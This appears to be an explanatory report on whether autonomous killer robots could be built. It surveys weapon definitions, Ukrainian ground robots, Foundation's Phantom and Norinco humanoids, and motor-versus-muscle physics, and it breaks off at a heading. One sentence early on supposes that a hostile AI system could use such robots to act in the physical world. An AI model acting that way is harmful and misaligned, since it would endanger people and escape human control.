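# Could autonomous lethal robots with superhuman strength and self-maintenance be built?

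## What would such a machine have to do?

In everyday speech, a killer robot is a machine that hunts and kills people without anyone controlling it. Fictional killer robots are usually also stronger and faster than any person, they never tire, they repair their own damage, and there are always more of them. Soldiers and diplomats use the term autonomous weapon for a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition applies regardless of whether the weapon walks, how much it can lift or who maintains it.

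People often treat evidence for one of these ideas as if it supported the other. For example, they might wrongly take a drone's ability to pick out a truck and dive on it as proof that a robot could fight its way up a staircase, or a humanoid's somersault as proof that software can tell a soldier from a farmer.

### Where the picture comes from

The word "robot" comes from a story of this kind. The Czech writer Karel Čapek published the play *R.U.R.* (for *Rossum's Universal Robots*) in 1920, and it opened in January 1921. A company sells artificial workers, who rebel and wipe out humanity. Čapek's robots are closer to synthetic flesh than to machinery, but the play already has most of the elements of later robot stories. It also includes a difficulty that later versions tend to drop, which is that the robots cannot replace themselves, because one of the human characters burns the only recipe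 for making them before the robots win.

The machine in the film *The Terminator* (1984) combines autonomy, superhuman strength and self-maintenance in a single body. It hunts people on its own, outmatches everyone it meets and repairs its own arm in a rented room.

In the early 2010s, arms control campaigners adopted the name "killer robots" and gave it a narrower meaning. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, uses the name for systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. That definition includes nothing about strength, stamina or repair. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), from the Turkish news site Anews, warns that the phrase suggests a robot soldier, although these weapons are defined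 by their function rather than their appearance. In writing on AI risk, the robots matter because a hostile AI system could use them to act in the physical world, or a small group could use them to seize power without needing soldiers to obey.

### Five requirements

Such a machine would have to meet five requirements, and a machine could meet any one of them while failing the rest. The threshold for each is a matter of judgement, but it should be possible to test whether a machine meets it.

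**Strength and speed beyond a person's.** Cranes and lorries have long been stronger and faster than people, so this requirement means little unless the machine is limited in size and carries its own power supply. A fair standard is one untethered robot of about 100 kilograms that can both lift 200 kilograms off the ground and run at 10 metres per second. That speed is slightly below the average for the men's 100-metre world record, and hardly any soldier could do both.

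The robot would have to **operate in the field for 24 hours on the energy it sets out with**, including walking about 30 kilometres with a load, as trained infantry can. It would also use energy while standing still, because its sensors and computers draw power.

**Self-maintenance** means recharging, inspecting, servicing and repairing the machine without human help. A reasonable test is a month of work without anyone touching the machine, even to swap a battery, wipe a lens or tighten a bolt. The machine has to be working during that month because one that does very little, such as a landmine, can go untouched for years.

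A month of continuous running is 720 hours. If breakdowns come at a constant average rate, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is e^(−t/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures, measured in operating hours. A robot with an MTBF of 720 hours has only a 37% chance of getting through the month without a breakdown. For a 90% chance, it needs an MTBF of about 6,800 hours, or more than nine months of non-stop operation. The alternative is self-repair, by the robot or another machine, which could let it break down far more often and still pass.

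**Selecting and attacking targets without a human.** The bare definition of an autonomous weapon is very easy to meet, as the example of mines will show. The robot most people imagine would have to do much more. It would have to complete a whole mission with the radio link off, attacking targets that no person selected, in an area where civilians are moving about, and make no more mistaken attacks than a trained soldier would. An attacker who does not care whom the weapon kills can drop the last condition, which makes the task considerably easier.

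**Continued supply of parts and replacements.** A force meets this requirement if it maintains its numbers for a year, replacing worn parts, spent ammunition and lost machines without using anything people make or deliver during that year. A useful measure is closure, the share of a machine's parts and materials that a production system can make without outside supply. High closure can be misleading, because a factory that makes 95% of a robot still can't complete a robot if the missing 5% includes the computer chips. A stockpile of chips would delay the shortage without raising closure.

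### One body or many machines

Either a single robot would have to meet all five demands, as in the film, or a system of many machines would have to meet them together. Most disagreement about whether such robots could exist arises because some people mean the single robot and others mean the system.

A single robot has to divide a limited weight among these requirements. A bigger battery lets it run longer, but carrying the battery uses energy. Tools and spare parts for self-repair also add weight. The fifth requirement hardly makes sense for a single robot, which would need its own mine, refinery and chip plant to meet it.

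The work could instead be divided among several kinds of machine. Small drones would attack, larger vehicles would bring batteries and ammunition, robot arms in a fixed workshop would replace broken parts, and a factory elsewhere would make new ones. None of these machines would need to be remarkable. The need for superhuman strength would nearly disappear, because a forklift could do the lifting and a drone could do the chasing. However, the machines would have to find and communicate with one another while an enemy tried to stop them, and the enemy could attack the workshop and factory, which can't move.

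A single robot either needs hands-on human help or it doesn't, but for a system, independence from people is also a matter of degree. Ten thousand drones supported by forty technicians still depend on human beings, but whoever employs those technicians needs the consent of very few people for a force of that size.

Someone thinking of drones and the depots that service them can say that killer robots are nearly here, while someone thinking of a humanoid that runs out of battery can call the idea absurd. They may both be right, because they are describing different machines. The policy debate is also shifting its attention from single machines to systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from an American law and policy site, raises the possibility that autonomy will in future lie less in any one weapon than in a network of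 connected platforms. That would make rules written for individual weapons harder to apply.

### What "autonomous" means

A weapon's autonomy depends on which of its functions run without a person. An attack is a sequence of steps, which soldiers call the "kill chain". Engineers can automate these steps separately, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) explains. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish four: moving, finding possible targets, choosing among them, and firing. A vehicle may drive itself across a field while a person at a screen chooses the target and fires.

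The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 version used "human operator". The 2023 version dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person, and Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the change left the definition intact. A system still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can call off the attack; the Department calls such systems "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them, decide when to fire and steer itself to them in the final approach.

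The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same way. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) counts a weapon as autonomous if sensor readings trigger the use of force by matching a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Matching that profile is enough to count as "selecting" a target. The weapon can be crude and doesn't have to use AI, so the ICRC includes mines. A weapon does not qualify just because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that somebody set beforehand. The wording of a later text, ICRC (2026), is even closer to the Pentagon's.

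The table sorts a few familiar weapons by function to show how the two definitions apply. The Harpy, in the last row, is an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks enemy radars.

| Weapon | Moving | Finding | Choosing | Firing | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robot under remote control | Person | Person | Person | Person | No |
| Self-driving vehicle with a remotely controlled gun | Machine | Person | Person | Person | No |
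| Drone that steers itself onto a target its pilot has marked | Pilot, then machine | Person | Person | Machine | No; semi-autonomous in US terms |
| Landmine | None | Machine | Machine | Machine | Yes for the ICRC; the US directive does not apply to mines |
| Ship's gun against incoming missiles, in automatic mode | Carried by the ship | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless an operator stops it | Yes |
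| Harpy | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Arguably yes, according to Just Security |

The top row is teleoperation, in which a person at a distance controls the robot over radio, cable or satellite. The Department of Defense uses the term "remotely operated platform" for a vehicle actively controlled by an operator who is not aboard. Teleoperation is easy to mistake for autonomy, because film of an armed robot in Ukraine or at a Chinese parade looks the same whether software or a soldier out of shot is steering. More generally, Anews reports that public information often does not establish how far people took part in a given attack.

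By these definitions, autonomous weapons have existed for a long time and are very different from the popular picture of them. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where there are no civilians or barriers keep civilians out, many are stationary, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and armies have used them with far less restraint.

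The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous is also less firm than the table suggests. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then searches for them one by one, the directive does not settle whether it is still attacking the group that a person selected.

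A weapon can also be capable of more autonomy than its operators use. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. But an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, so the drone is used as a semi-autonomous weapon. A description of present practice should go by that use, but capacity matters more to the question of what is possible, because an army can change its operating procedure much faster than it can design a new drone.

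States have not agreed on any of this. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, found no agreed definition in use in international forums, and no treaty has supplied one since. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss these weapons, gave a group of experts two more years to work out an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it would be legally binding. The wording of the US directive may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

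### Possible, demonstrated, fielded

"Could it be built?" is an ambiguous question, and the answer depends on the grade of evidence somebody will accept.

The weakest grade of possibility is physical possibility, which is easy to meet because it requires only that no law of nature rules the machine out. A horse is stronger and faster than a person, lives off grass, heals its own wounds and reproduces, so a body can have four of the five properties without breaking any law of physics. But an engineer can learn very little about motors and batteries from this example.

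A single demonstration comes next, meaning that somebody built the thing and it worked at least once. How much this proves depends on the conditions, especially whether it used a power cable or a hidden operator, and whether many attempts failed before the one on film.

The most demanding grade is a machine fielded in large numbers. The Department of Defense uses "fielding" only for weapons available for or in operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Fielding a weapon in large numbers is a harder test than reaching the top of the readiness scale engineers often use, which runs from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (proven in operation). A single spacecraft can earn a 9 with a whole laboratory looking after it, while a widely fielded weapon has to work for thousands of tired soldiers who did not build it.

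A single machine would need all the required abilities at once. One robot that is strong, another that runs all day and a third that changes its own battery do not show that one machine can do all three.

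## What can military ground robots and humanoids do today?

Most of the evidence on how robots perform in ground combat comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies use them. Ground robots, which military writers usually call unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), move on wheels, tracks or legs. Armies have barely begun to try out humanoids, which have two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions.

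### Supply runs in Ukraine

Ukrainian brigades turned to ground robots because small drones had made the roads near the front too dangerous for drivers. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target using the view from an onboard camera. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), these drones have in effect closed a strip along the front to the vehicles that used to bring supplies, rotate troops and collect the wounded. A robot can make the same trip without a driver who could be killed if a drone hits it.

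Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes a monthly count of these trips. According to 24 Kanal's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026), the count rose every month, from 7,511 missions in January 2026 to 14,059 in May and 31,398 in October, or roughly a thousand a day. The ten months add up to about 171,000 missions. Russia uses ground robots too, and the Ukrainian ministry claims to have hit 4,073 of them between January and late November, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026).

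The mission count is better evidence than most wartime claims because units log their missions in Delta, the Ukrainian forces' digital system for following the battle, and earn credit only for confirmed ones. They spend this credit, called "e-points", on new drones and robots, so they have good reason to log every mission they complete. The Kyiv Independent explains that they log only successful missions, so the count can't be used to tell how many robots set out and never arrived.

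Some of the growth also comes from more units taking part. The number of units reporting robot missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*. If those months were January to May, as the mission total in the headline suggests, units averaged a little over 60 missions a month at both the start and the end. The total would then have nearly doubled because more units adopted robots or started reporting their missions.

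The 31,398 missions in the count were overwhelmingly supply runs and evacuations, not attacks. In *Over 7,000 missions in January* (2026), published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, recalled that robots had evacuated casualties only sporadically six months earlier. By October they were doing so routinely, but The Kyiv Independent still described the vast majority of missions as simple logistics runs. Ground robots also scout, lay and clear mines, launch drones and attack enemy positions.

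Ground robots typically carry 200 to 300 kilograms, according to *Machines instead of people* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. That is more than any infantryman could carry, but ordinary for a small vehicle. In October 2025 ground robots delivered nearly 300,000 kilograms of provisions, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Syrsky* (2025). That is about 1,000 to 1,500 typical loads. Comparing this with the ministry's mission count gives only a rough idea of how much the traffic has grown, because the commander's figure covers provisions and the ministry counts missions of every kind.

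The best public figure on how heavily a single machine is used concerns the Termit, a Ukrainian cargo robot. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a soldier who reported that his unit sent one Termit on 18 sorties in a month and that it spent 88.5 hours on the move. That averages just under five hours a sortie, or about an eighth of the month in motion. This is one soldier's account of one robot, and he may well have picked a good month, but it suggests that hard use today means a trip of several hours every day or two, with plenty of time in between for people to charge and repair the machine.

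People also do most of the driving. An operator steers the robot remotely, usually from a shelter, using its cameras. Ukrainian officers told Washington Technology (*A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*) that this is harder than flying a drone because the ground is full of obstacles. New operators from civilian life often need up to six weeks of training before they can work at the front, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*.

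### A machine gun at a crossroads

In the best-known case of a ground robot in combat, a single Droid TW 12.7 replaced an infantry team at a contested crossroads for 45 days in 2025. The Droid is a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. This one belonged to NC13, a strike-robot unit in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade. The brigade's parent formation, the 3rd Army Corps, described the mission to Washington Technology as Ukraine's first fully robotic defence of a position.

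"Fully robotic" here means that no soldier stood at the crossroads. The title of *Our terminator* (2025), by the Ukrainian military news agency ArmyInform, makes a misleading film comparison, because soldiers controlled the robot from a secure shelter. A corps spokesperson said the operator was about 10 kilometres away. Drones overhead continuously sent back images of the area. After they detected movement and someone confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired the gun. The manufacturer says that the Droid can do some of its own driving, but people chose the targets and decided when to shoot.

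The robot also needed servicing every two days, according to a Business Insider interview with the commander of NC13, call sign Makar, relayed in Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026). His crew was about 4 kilometres from the line of contact. Each service took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought more batteries. That makes about 22 services over 45 days. If the robot otherwise stood guard continuously, it was out of action 4 to 8% of the time. This is impressive for a machine under fire, but far short of operating for a month without human maintenance.

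Accounts differ on whether the robot stood guard the rest of the time. According to Defence Leaders, which drew on an interview Makar gave to DevDroid, the robot drove out to the crossroads each day and withdrew to a covered spot each evening. The interview in Charter 97 mentions only the service every two days and says that the robot moved between positions when the command post asked it to. ArmyInform's wording, that the robot "went on combat duty" for 45 consecutive days, fits either version. If the robot withdrew every night, it worked 45 daytime shifts, and something else must have guarded the crossroads in the dark, perhaps the aerial drones.

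The reported dates also conflict. Washington Technology places the mission in the summer of 2025, but Charter 97 reports that NC13 was only founded that September. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) had reported the story by 20 November. A 45-day mission after the company was founded is therefore just about possible, but it would not have been in the summer.

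These discrepancies don't suggest that the episode was invented, and the 3rd Army Corps released footage of the robot in action in December 2025. But the footage can't establish that the robot held off every attack for six weeks. That claim comes entirely from the unit, its corps and the manufacturer. DevDroid sells the robot, and NC13 relies partly on crowdfunding to buy equipment, so both benefit from reports of its success. No Russian account or independent observer has confirmed the number or strength of the attacks.

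The robot was teleoperated, with an unusually good view from the air, but at least one account makes it sound autonomous. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, "the AI system directly engaged enemy forces". The entry lists both the robot's ability to find its way across terrain and its remote piloting, but the summary implies that the robot fought by itself.

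Holding ground with a machine gun suits a robot fairly well because the robot can mostly stay still. Attacking is harder, but Ukrainian units have tried that too. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* describes how the Khartiya brigade used 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots to take a Russian position north of Kharkiv. In footage watched by Wall Street Journal reporters, Russian FPV drones dived at the robots, and one robot, after a near miss, fired back at the Russian line with its machine gun. The brigade then sent people in to secure the position. More recently, Ukrainian forces used 28 ground robots in an assault near Lyman, according to 24 Kanal.

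The Lowy Institute reports that Andriy Biletskyi, commander of the 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units making full use of ground robots could need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and up to 80% fewer in the longer run. These figures are his hopes, and his corps told Washington Technology that the robots never have enough battery charge or ammunition. The Khartiya brigade also still needed foot soldiers to occupy what its machines had taken.

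### The Phantom and its disputed trial

The ground robots in Ukraine look like small vehicles. Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, has tried harder than any other company to sell an army something closer to the film robot. Its first humanoid, the Phantom MK-1, is about the size of a man and can handle pistols, shotguns and rifles, according to a *Time* report cited in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026).

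The company says two Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots went to Ukraine for tests in February 2026. *Time* reported that they were meant to support reconnaissance at the front, but the chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, later told CNBC that they had mostly carried supplies in dangerous areas. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026), citing that interview, reports that the MK-1 could carry only about 20 kilograms, was not waterproof, and had a battery that ran down too quickly for use on any scale. DefenseMirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* (2026) adds that one of the robots had fallen several times when *Time*'s journalists visited.

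It is doubtful that the trial took place. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) cites Craig Smith, a journalist who travelled with the Foundation team and said that the robots never entered Ukraine. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations had taken place. Mike LeBlanc, one of Foundation's founders, then wrote in an email that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". Focal News is a small local news site in San Francisco, but it names a witness and a Ukrainian body that would have known, and LeBlanc's email seems to back away from the claim. The reports supporting the trial, from Militarnyi and The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*, both relied on Pathak's interview with CNBC. Until a Ukrainian unit describes working with the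 robots, the trial is best treated as an unconfirmed company claim.

Foundation's numbers call for the same caution. Militarnyi and The Next Web put the MK-1's payload at about 20 kilograms. *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times, gives 40 kilograms. Foundation has advertised Pentagon contracts worth $24 million, but according to Focal News, federal spending records show four contracts totalling $3.22 million, all held by a subsidiary. Pathak told the Journal that the company had deployed only around ten robots, some of them in car factories.

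Demonstrations of military tasks have not gone smoothly either. In a July 2026 demonstration reported by Focal News, an MK-1 failed to finish loading mortar shells within 15 minutes. Scott Patterson, a former Marine who runs his own robotics company, watched a video of it and asked why anyone would want a humanoid for the job when an automatic turret could do it.

Foundation presented a successor, the Phantom MK2, in November 2026, about seven months later than it had originally promised. *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов* (Antipov, 2026) lists the company's claims. The robot weighs about 88 kilograms and can carry up to 90 if it holds the load close to its body. Its 3 kilowatt-hour battery lasts four to six hours, or less under a full load. It is sealed against dust and water, and crews can swap a damaged joint on the spot. These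 changes address nearly all the main complaints about the MK-1. However, the only evidence for them is Foundation's own videos of a test rig and of the robot getting wet and dusty. Antipov notes that no independent test has shown it carrying the maximum load in bad weather.

As far as public reports show, Foundation has not sent the new robot to Ukraine as it did the previous model, although Pathak had promised to send some there during 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2* (2026) repeats the company's account of the first trial but mentions no delivery of the MK2. Production is due to start only in early 2027, and Foundation may have financial problems by then, since it ran short of cash in the autumn and paid its staff late.

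The Wall Street Journal judged that the Phantom was far from being able to work for long periods in unfamiliar places with little human help. Foundation says its defence work currently involves carrying supplies, although it would consider arming the robots if the American military asked. The company also says a person should make the final decision to use force, but Pathak told CNBC that in some urgent situations the robots would have to decide for themselves.

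### China's humanoids and robot wolves

China makes most of the world's humanoids, about 95% of those shipped in 2025 by one bank's estimate, so its army could get them more easily than any other. In September 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 100 Chinese military procurement notices, studies, patents and company documents. It found plenty of military interest in humanoids but no evidence that China had deployed an armed one with an operational unit.

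The documents show that the army is still buying the basics for a modest research programme. In May 2025 it invited bids to supply one humanoid robot, with installation and training. A notice four months later, linked to the National University of Defense Technology, was for a system to help humanoids perceive and handle objects. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had won either tender. In June 2026 the army budgeted about $300,000 for equipment to collect and label the camera, radar and movement data from which humanoids learn.

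Chinese military researchers have described much more ambitious uses. In August 2025 researchers at the same university modelled an attack on an enemy-held building by two assault teams with a total of six "combat robots". The robots, a mix of humanoids, robot dogs and unmanned vehicles, would clear the building room by room alongside soldiers. The researchers assumed equipment they expected to be available in five to ten years. The Chinese command responsible for Taiwan has released a video of humanoids and robot dogs overwhelming the island's defences, but AI software generated the images, so they show how the command would like people to imagine such an attack.

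Better footage came on 3 December 2026, when Chinese state television showed a life-size military humanoid built by the state-owned arms company Norinco. The broadcast, which preceded the Zhuhai air show, included two quite different demonstrations.

In one sequence the robot, in a helmet and body armour, crawls forward, places a dummy demolition charge, kneels and waves to three four-legged "robot wolves" to signal that the way is clear. Neither *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) nor *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration* (Global Times) states who or what was controlling the robot. The wave may have been only for show, because the machines exchange data through a communications node on the humanoid.

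In another sequence, a television reporter controls a humanoid by wearing a suit that tracks her movements. The robot beside her copies them as she raises an arm, squats, stands up and walks. This is a real achievement in teleoperation, and it could let an engineer place a charge or inspect a chemical spill from a safe distance. But the reporter chose the movements, and she herself remarked that the humanoid "brain" had not yet had its breakthrough.

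Norinco's spokesman, Wang Xiaosen, said that the robot's optical and radar sensors allow it to navigate and patrol by itself. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified this. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Global Times that, judging by the video, the robot still needed a person to help it avoid obstacles. His view carries some weight because Global Times is a state newspaper with no obvious reason to disparage the robot. It is also unclear whether any Chinese unit has received one.

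Norinco had already published material in August about another humanoid, the Fuxi, which it presented as suitable for sentry duty, reconnaissance and patrols. The company offers a teleoperation system with it. According to Reuters, this would avoid what many robotics experts consider the hardest problem with humanoids, getting them to make all their own decisions.

The robot wolves have got further. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that state television showed them in July 2025 in an exercise of the 76th Group Army, the first time such machines had appeared in a publicised Chinese manoeuvre. Four legs make it easier to carry a weapon and move through tight spaces. The smaller wolf that appeared with the humanoid in December is meant to carry explosives and destroy itself in an attack. An exercise with soldiers is a harder test than a filmed display, but its organisers choose the ground and decide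 what can go wrong, so it doesn't show that the wolves could cope with an enemy jamming their radio links and shooting at them.

### The American competition

In 2025 the US Army also launched a competition to develop "militarized humanoid capabilities" that could eventually work beside soldiers. Reuters lists possible roles including reconnaissance, guard duty, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials and fighting in towns. Up to ten finalists were due to test their robots with military experts during 2026. Up to $1.25 million was available for follow-on contracts, which is enough for prototypes and trials but far too little to equip even a small unit.

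Humanoids appeal to both armies because towns are built for people. Stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors suit a body with two legs and two hands, Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS told The Next Web. Nobody has yet publicly shown a humanoid getting through such a building while someone tries to stop it. Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Reuters that he did not yet consider humanoids practical battlefield systems, but that they could be in five to ten years.

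| System | Task | Who controls it | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian supply and evacuation robots | Carrying ammunition, food, water and wounded soldiers | Mostly operators at a distance | Fielded in large numbers; the ministry counts confirmed missions |
| Droid TW 12.7 | Covering a crossroads with a machine gun for 45 days | An operator about 10 km away, with drones watching from above | Used in combat; the details come from the unit and the maker |
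| Phantom MK-1 | Supply runs in Ukraine | Not publicly established | Company claim; a journalist and Brave1 dispute it |
| Phantom MK2 | Carrying loads of up to 90 kg | Company says a person would decide on any use of force | Company demonstrations; no independent test |
| Norinco humanoid, copying a reporter | Squatting, standing and walking | The reporter, through a motion-tracking suit | Filmed demonstration |
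| Norinco humanoid, in body armour | Crawling and placing a dummy charge | Not disclosed | Filmed demonstration |
| Norinco humanoid, on patrol | Finding its way and patrolling alone | Software, according to Norinco | Company claim only |
| Chinese robot wolves | Accompanying troops; a new model carries explosives | Not disclosed | Shown in an army exercise and on film |
| US Army humanoid competition | Reconnaissance, hazardous work and urban combat | Depends on the entry | Prototype trials planned for 2026 |

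## Can a mobile robot be stronger and faster than a person?

The Phantom MK-1 could carry about 20 kilograms, far less than an infantryman can. In August 2026, another humanoid ran 100 metres faster than any person ever has, but the winning robot in the weightlifting competition at the same event lifted 16 kilograms, less than the weight of the empty bar in men's Olympic weightlifting. A robot can outperform people on one measure and fall short on another, so it helps to consider force, power, speed and sustained work separately.

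Force is how hard a machine can push, pull or lift. A joint produces turning force, or torque, measured in newton-metres (N·m). Power is the rate of doing work, which equals force multiplied by speed. A car jack can raise a tonne with hardly any power because it lifts very slowly. Sustained work depends on the power a person or machine can keep up for hours, which is usually far below the peak.

| | Best human performance | More ordinary performance |
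|---|---|---|
| Force | Over 500 kg off the floor; over 260 kg overhead | About 25 kg held close to the body, a common workplace guideline for men |
| Power | About 2,000 watts for a few seconds on a bicycle | A few hundred watts when running upstairs |
| Speed | 100 m in 9.58 s, an average of 10.4 m/s | Jogging at about 3 m/s |
| Sustained work | About 400 watts for an hour on a bicycle; a marathon at about 21 km/h | About 75 watts through an eight-hour day of manual labour |

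The jogging and marathon speeds come from a review, *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?*, which found that the older, hydraulic version of the humanoid Atlas could run at only 2.5 m/s. Different people set the records in the middle column, and nobody who can lift 500 kilograms off the floor can also run a marathon at 21 km/h. A robot that matched all four records would therefore combine strength and speed in a way no person ever has.

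### Motors, gears, oil and artificial muscle

Most legged robots now use electric motors. A motor's torque rises in proportion to the current in its coils, but the heat rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces four times as much heat. A motor can therefore deliver its peak torque only briefly. Its continuous torque, the most it can sustain without overheating, is much lower.

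Motors spin much faster than a knee or shoulder needs to turn, so engineers put gears between the motor and the joint. A gear ratio of 100:1 multiplies the torque by 100, minus friction losses, and divides the speed by 100. It also makes the joint hard to push from outside. When a foot hits the ground, the impact has to spin the motor backwards through the gears, and the motor's resistance to this grows with the square of the gear ratio. With 100:1 gears, the same motor resists about 300 times as strongly as it would with the 5.8:1 gears in one version of MIT's four-legged Cheetah robot.

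When a robot's foot hits the ground, the impact is over before the motor can respond, so the leg has to yield mechanically. Low gear ratios allow this. With high ratios, engineers can put a spring between the gears and the limb, which protects the gears but adds weight and makes the joint harder to control precisely. Honda's humanoid ASIMO had high-ratio gears and no such springs, and it walked stiffly and wasted a lot of energy, according to *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024).

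In a hydraulic actuator, a pump forces oil into a cylinder, where it pushes a piston. At a pressure of 200 bar, a piston two centimetres across pushes with about 6,300 newtons, enough to hold up 640 kilograms. Closing a valve traps the oil, so the cylinder can hold its load with almost no further power. This makes hydraulics well suited to diggers and cranes. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) accept that hydraulics may beat both motors and muscles in torque and power per kilogram, but note that hydraulic systems are often much less efficient and need a heavy set of pumps and pipes. In BigDog, a 109-kilogram four-legged robot, the engine, pump, oil tank and related parts weighed about 21 kilograms without fuel. Boston Dynamics, which built BigDog, retired its hydraulic Atlas robot in 2024 and replaced it with an electric one.

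Artificial muscles are materials that change shape in response to voltage, heat or pressure. In the 2007 review *Mobile Robots*, Madden judged that they already outperformed natural muscle in most respects and expected robots with such fibres to outrun people eventually. Robots have since outrun people, but they used geared electric motors. Burden and colleagues found that artificial muscles still had many limitations. Some change length by only a few per cent, while others are powerful for their weight but need very high voltages.

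### How motors compare with muscle

Burden collected measurements of both kinds of actuator, and the figures below are a selection. Torque per kilogram (torque density) is a better guide to lifting, and power per kilogram to sprinting and jumping.

| Actuator | Peak torque (N·m per kg) | Power (watts per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle, full range across animals | 6 to 133 | 50 to 350 |
| Human muscles that bend the elbow | 133 | not given |
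| Largest hind-leg muscles of a greyhound | 6 to 10 | not given |
| Electric motor without gears | 14 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| MIT Cheetah motor with 5.8:1 gears | 86 | not given |
| Robot joint with 100:1 gears and a spring | 48 | 426 |
| Robotic ankle with a screw drive and a spring | 164 | 329 |

Some motors have more power per kilogram than muscle and some have more torque, but no single motor in the table has a clear advantage in both. The motors that deliver thousands of watts per kilogram have no gears and produce little torque. The robotic ankle has more torque per kilogram than any muscle listed, but only about as much power as the best muscle. The comparison also leaves out the battery and the frame, and it uses peak figures that a motor can't sustain for long. It is fair to conclude that a good electric joint now matches human muscle of the same weight for short efforts, but not that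 robots should be ten times as strong as people.

### Holding 25 kilograms at arm's length

Suppose a robot holds a 25-kilogram weight in one hand, straight out in front of it, with the hand 0.7 metres from the shoulder. Few people could do this for more than a moment. The torque at the shoulder is the mass times gravity times the distance:

25 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 172 N·m

If the arm itself weighs 5 kilograms and its centre of mass is halfway along, it adds about 17 N·m, for a total of 189 N·m. One of the actuators in Burden's data, a motor with 100:1 gears designed for robot arms, weighs 1.8 kilograms and has a peak torque of 182 N·m, just under what is needed. A slightly heavier one could hold the arm and its load for a few seconds.

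Holding the weight for an hour is much harder. If the actuator can sustain a third of its peak torque indefinitely, which is plausible for a geared motor without special cooling, its continuous torque is about 61 N·m. Holding the weight takes about three times that torque and so produces more than nine times as much heat as the actuator can get rid of. To stay cool, the robot would need an actuator roughly three times as big, weighing about 5.6 kilograms, for one direction of movement at one shoulder. The elbow needs about 86 N·m to hold the same weight, and a heavier elbow actuator adds to the load on the shoulder.

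While the robot holds the weight still, nothing moves, so it does no useful work and all the electricity that goes into the coils turns into heat. Human muscle also uses energy to hold a weight still, which is why the arm soon starts to shake. A brake on the joint could hold the weight instead, as it does on a crane, but the arm could not move while the brake was on.

The load's distance from the shoulder matters as much as its weight. If the robot pulls the load in to 0.25 metres, the torque falls to about 61 N·m, which the 1.8-kilogram actuator could hold more or less indefinitely. A payload figure therefore means little unless the maker also says how far from the body the robot can hold the load and for how long.

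### The Robot Games

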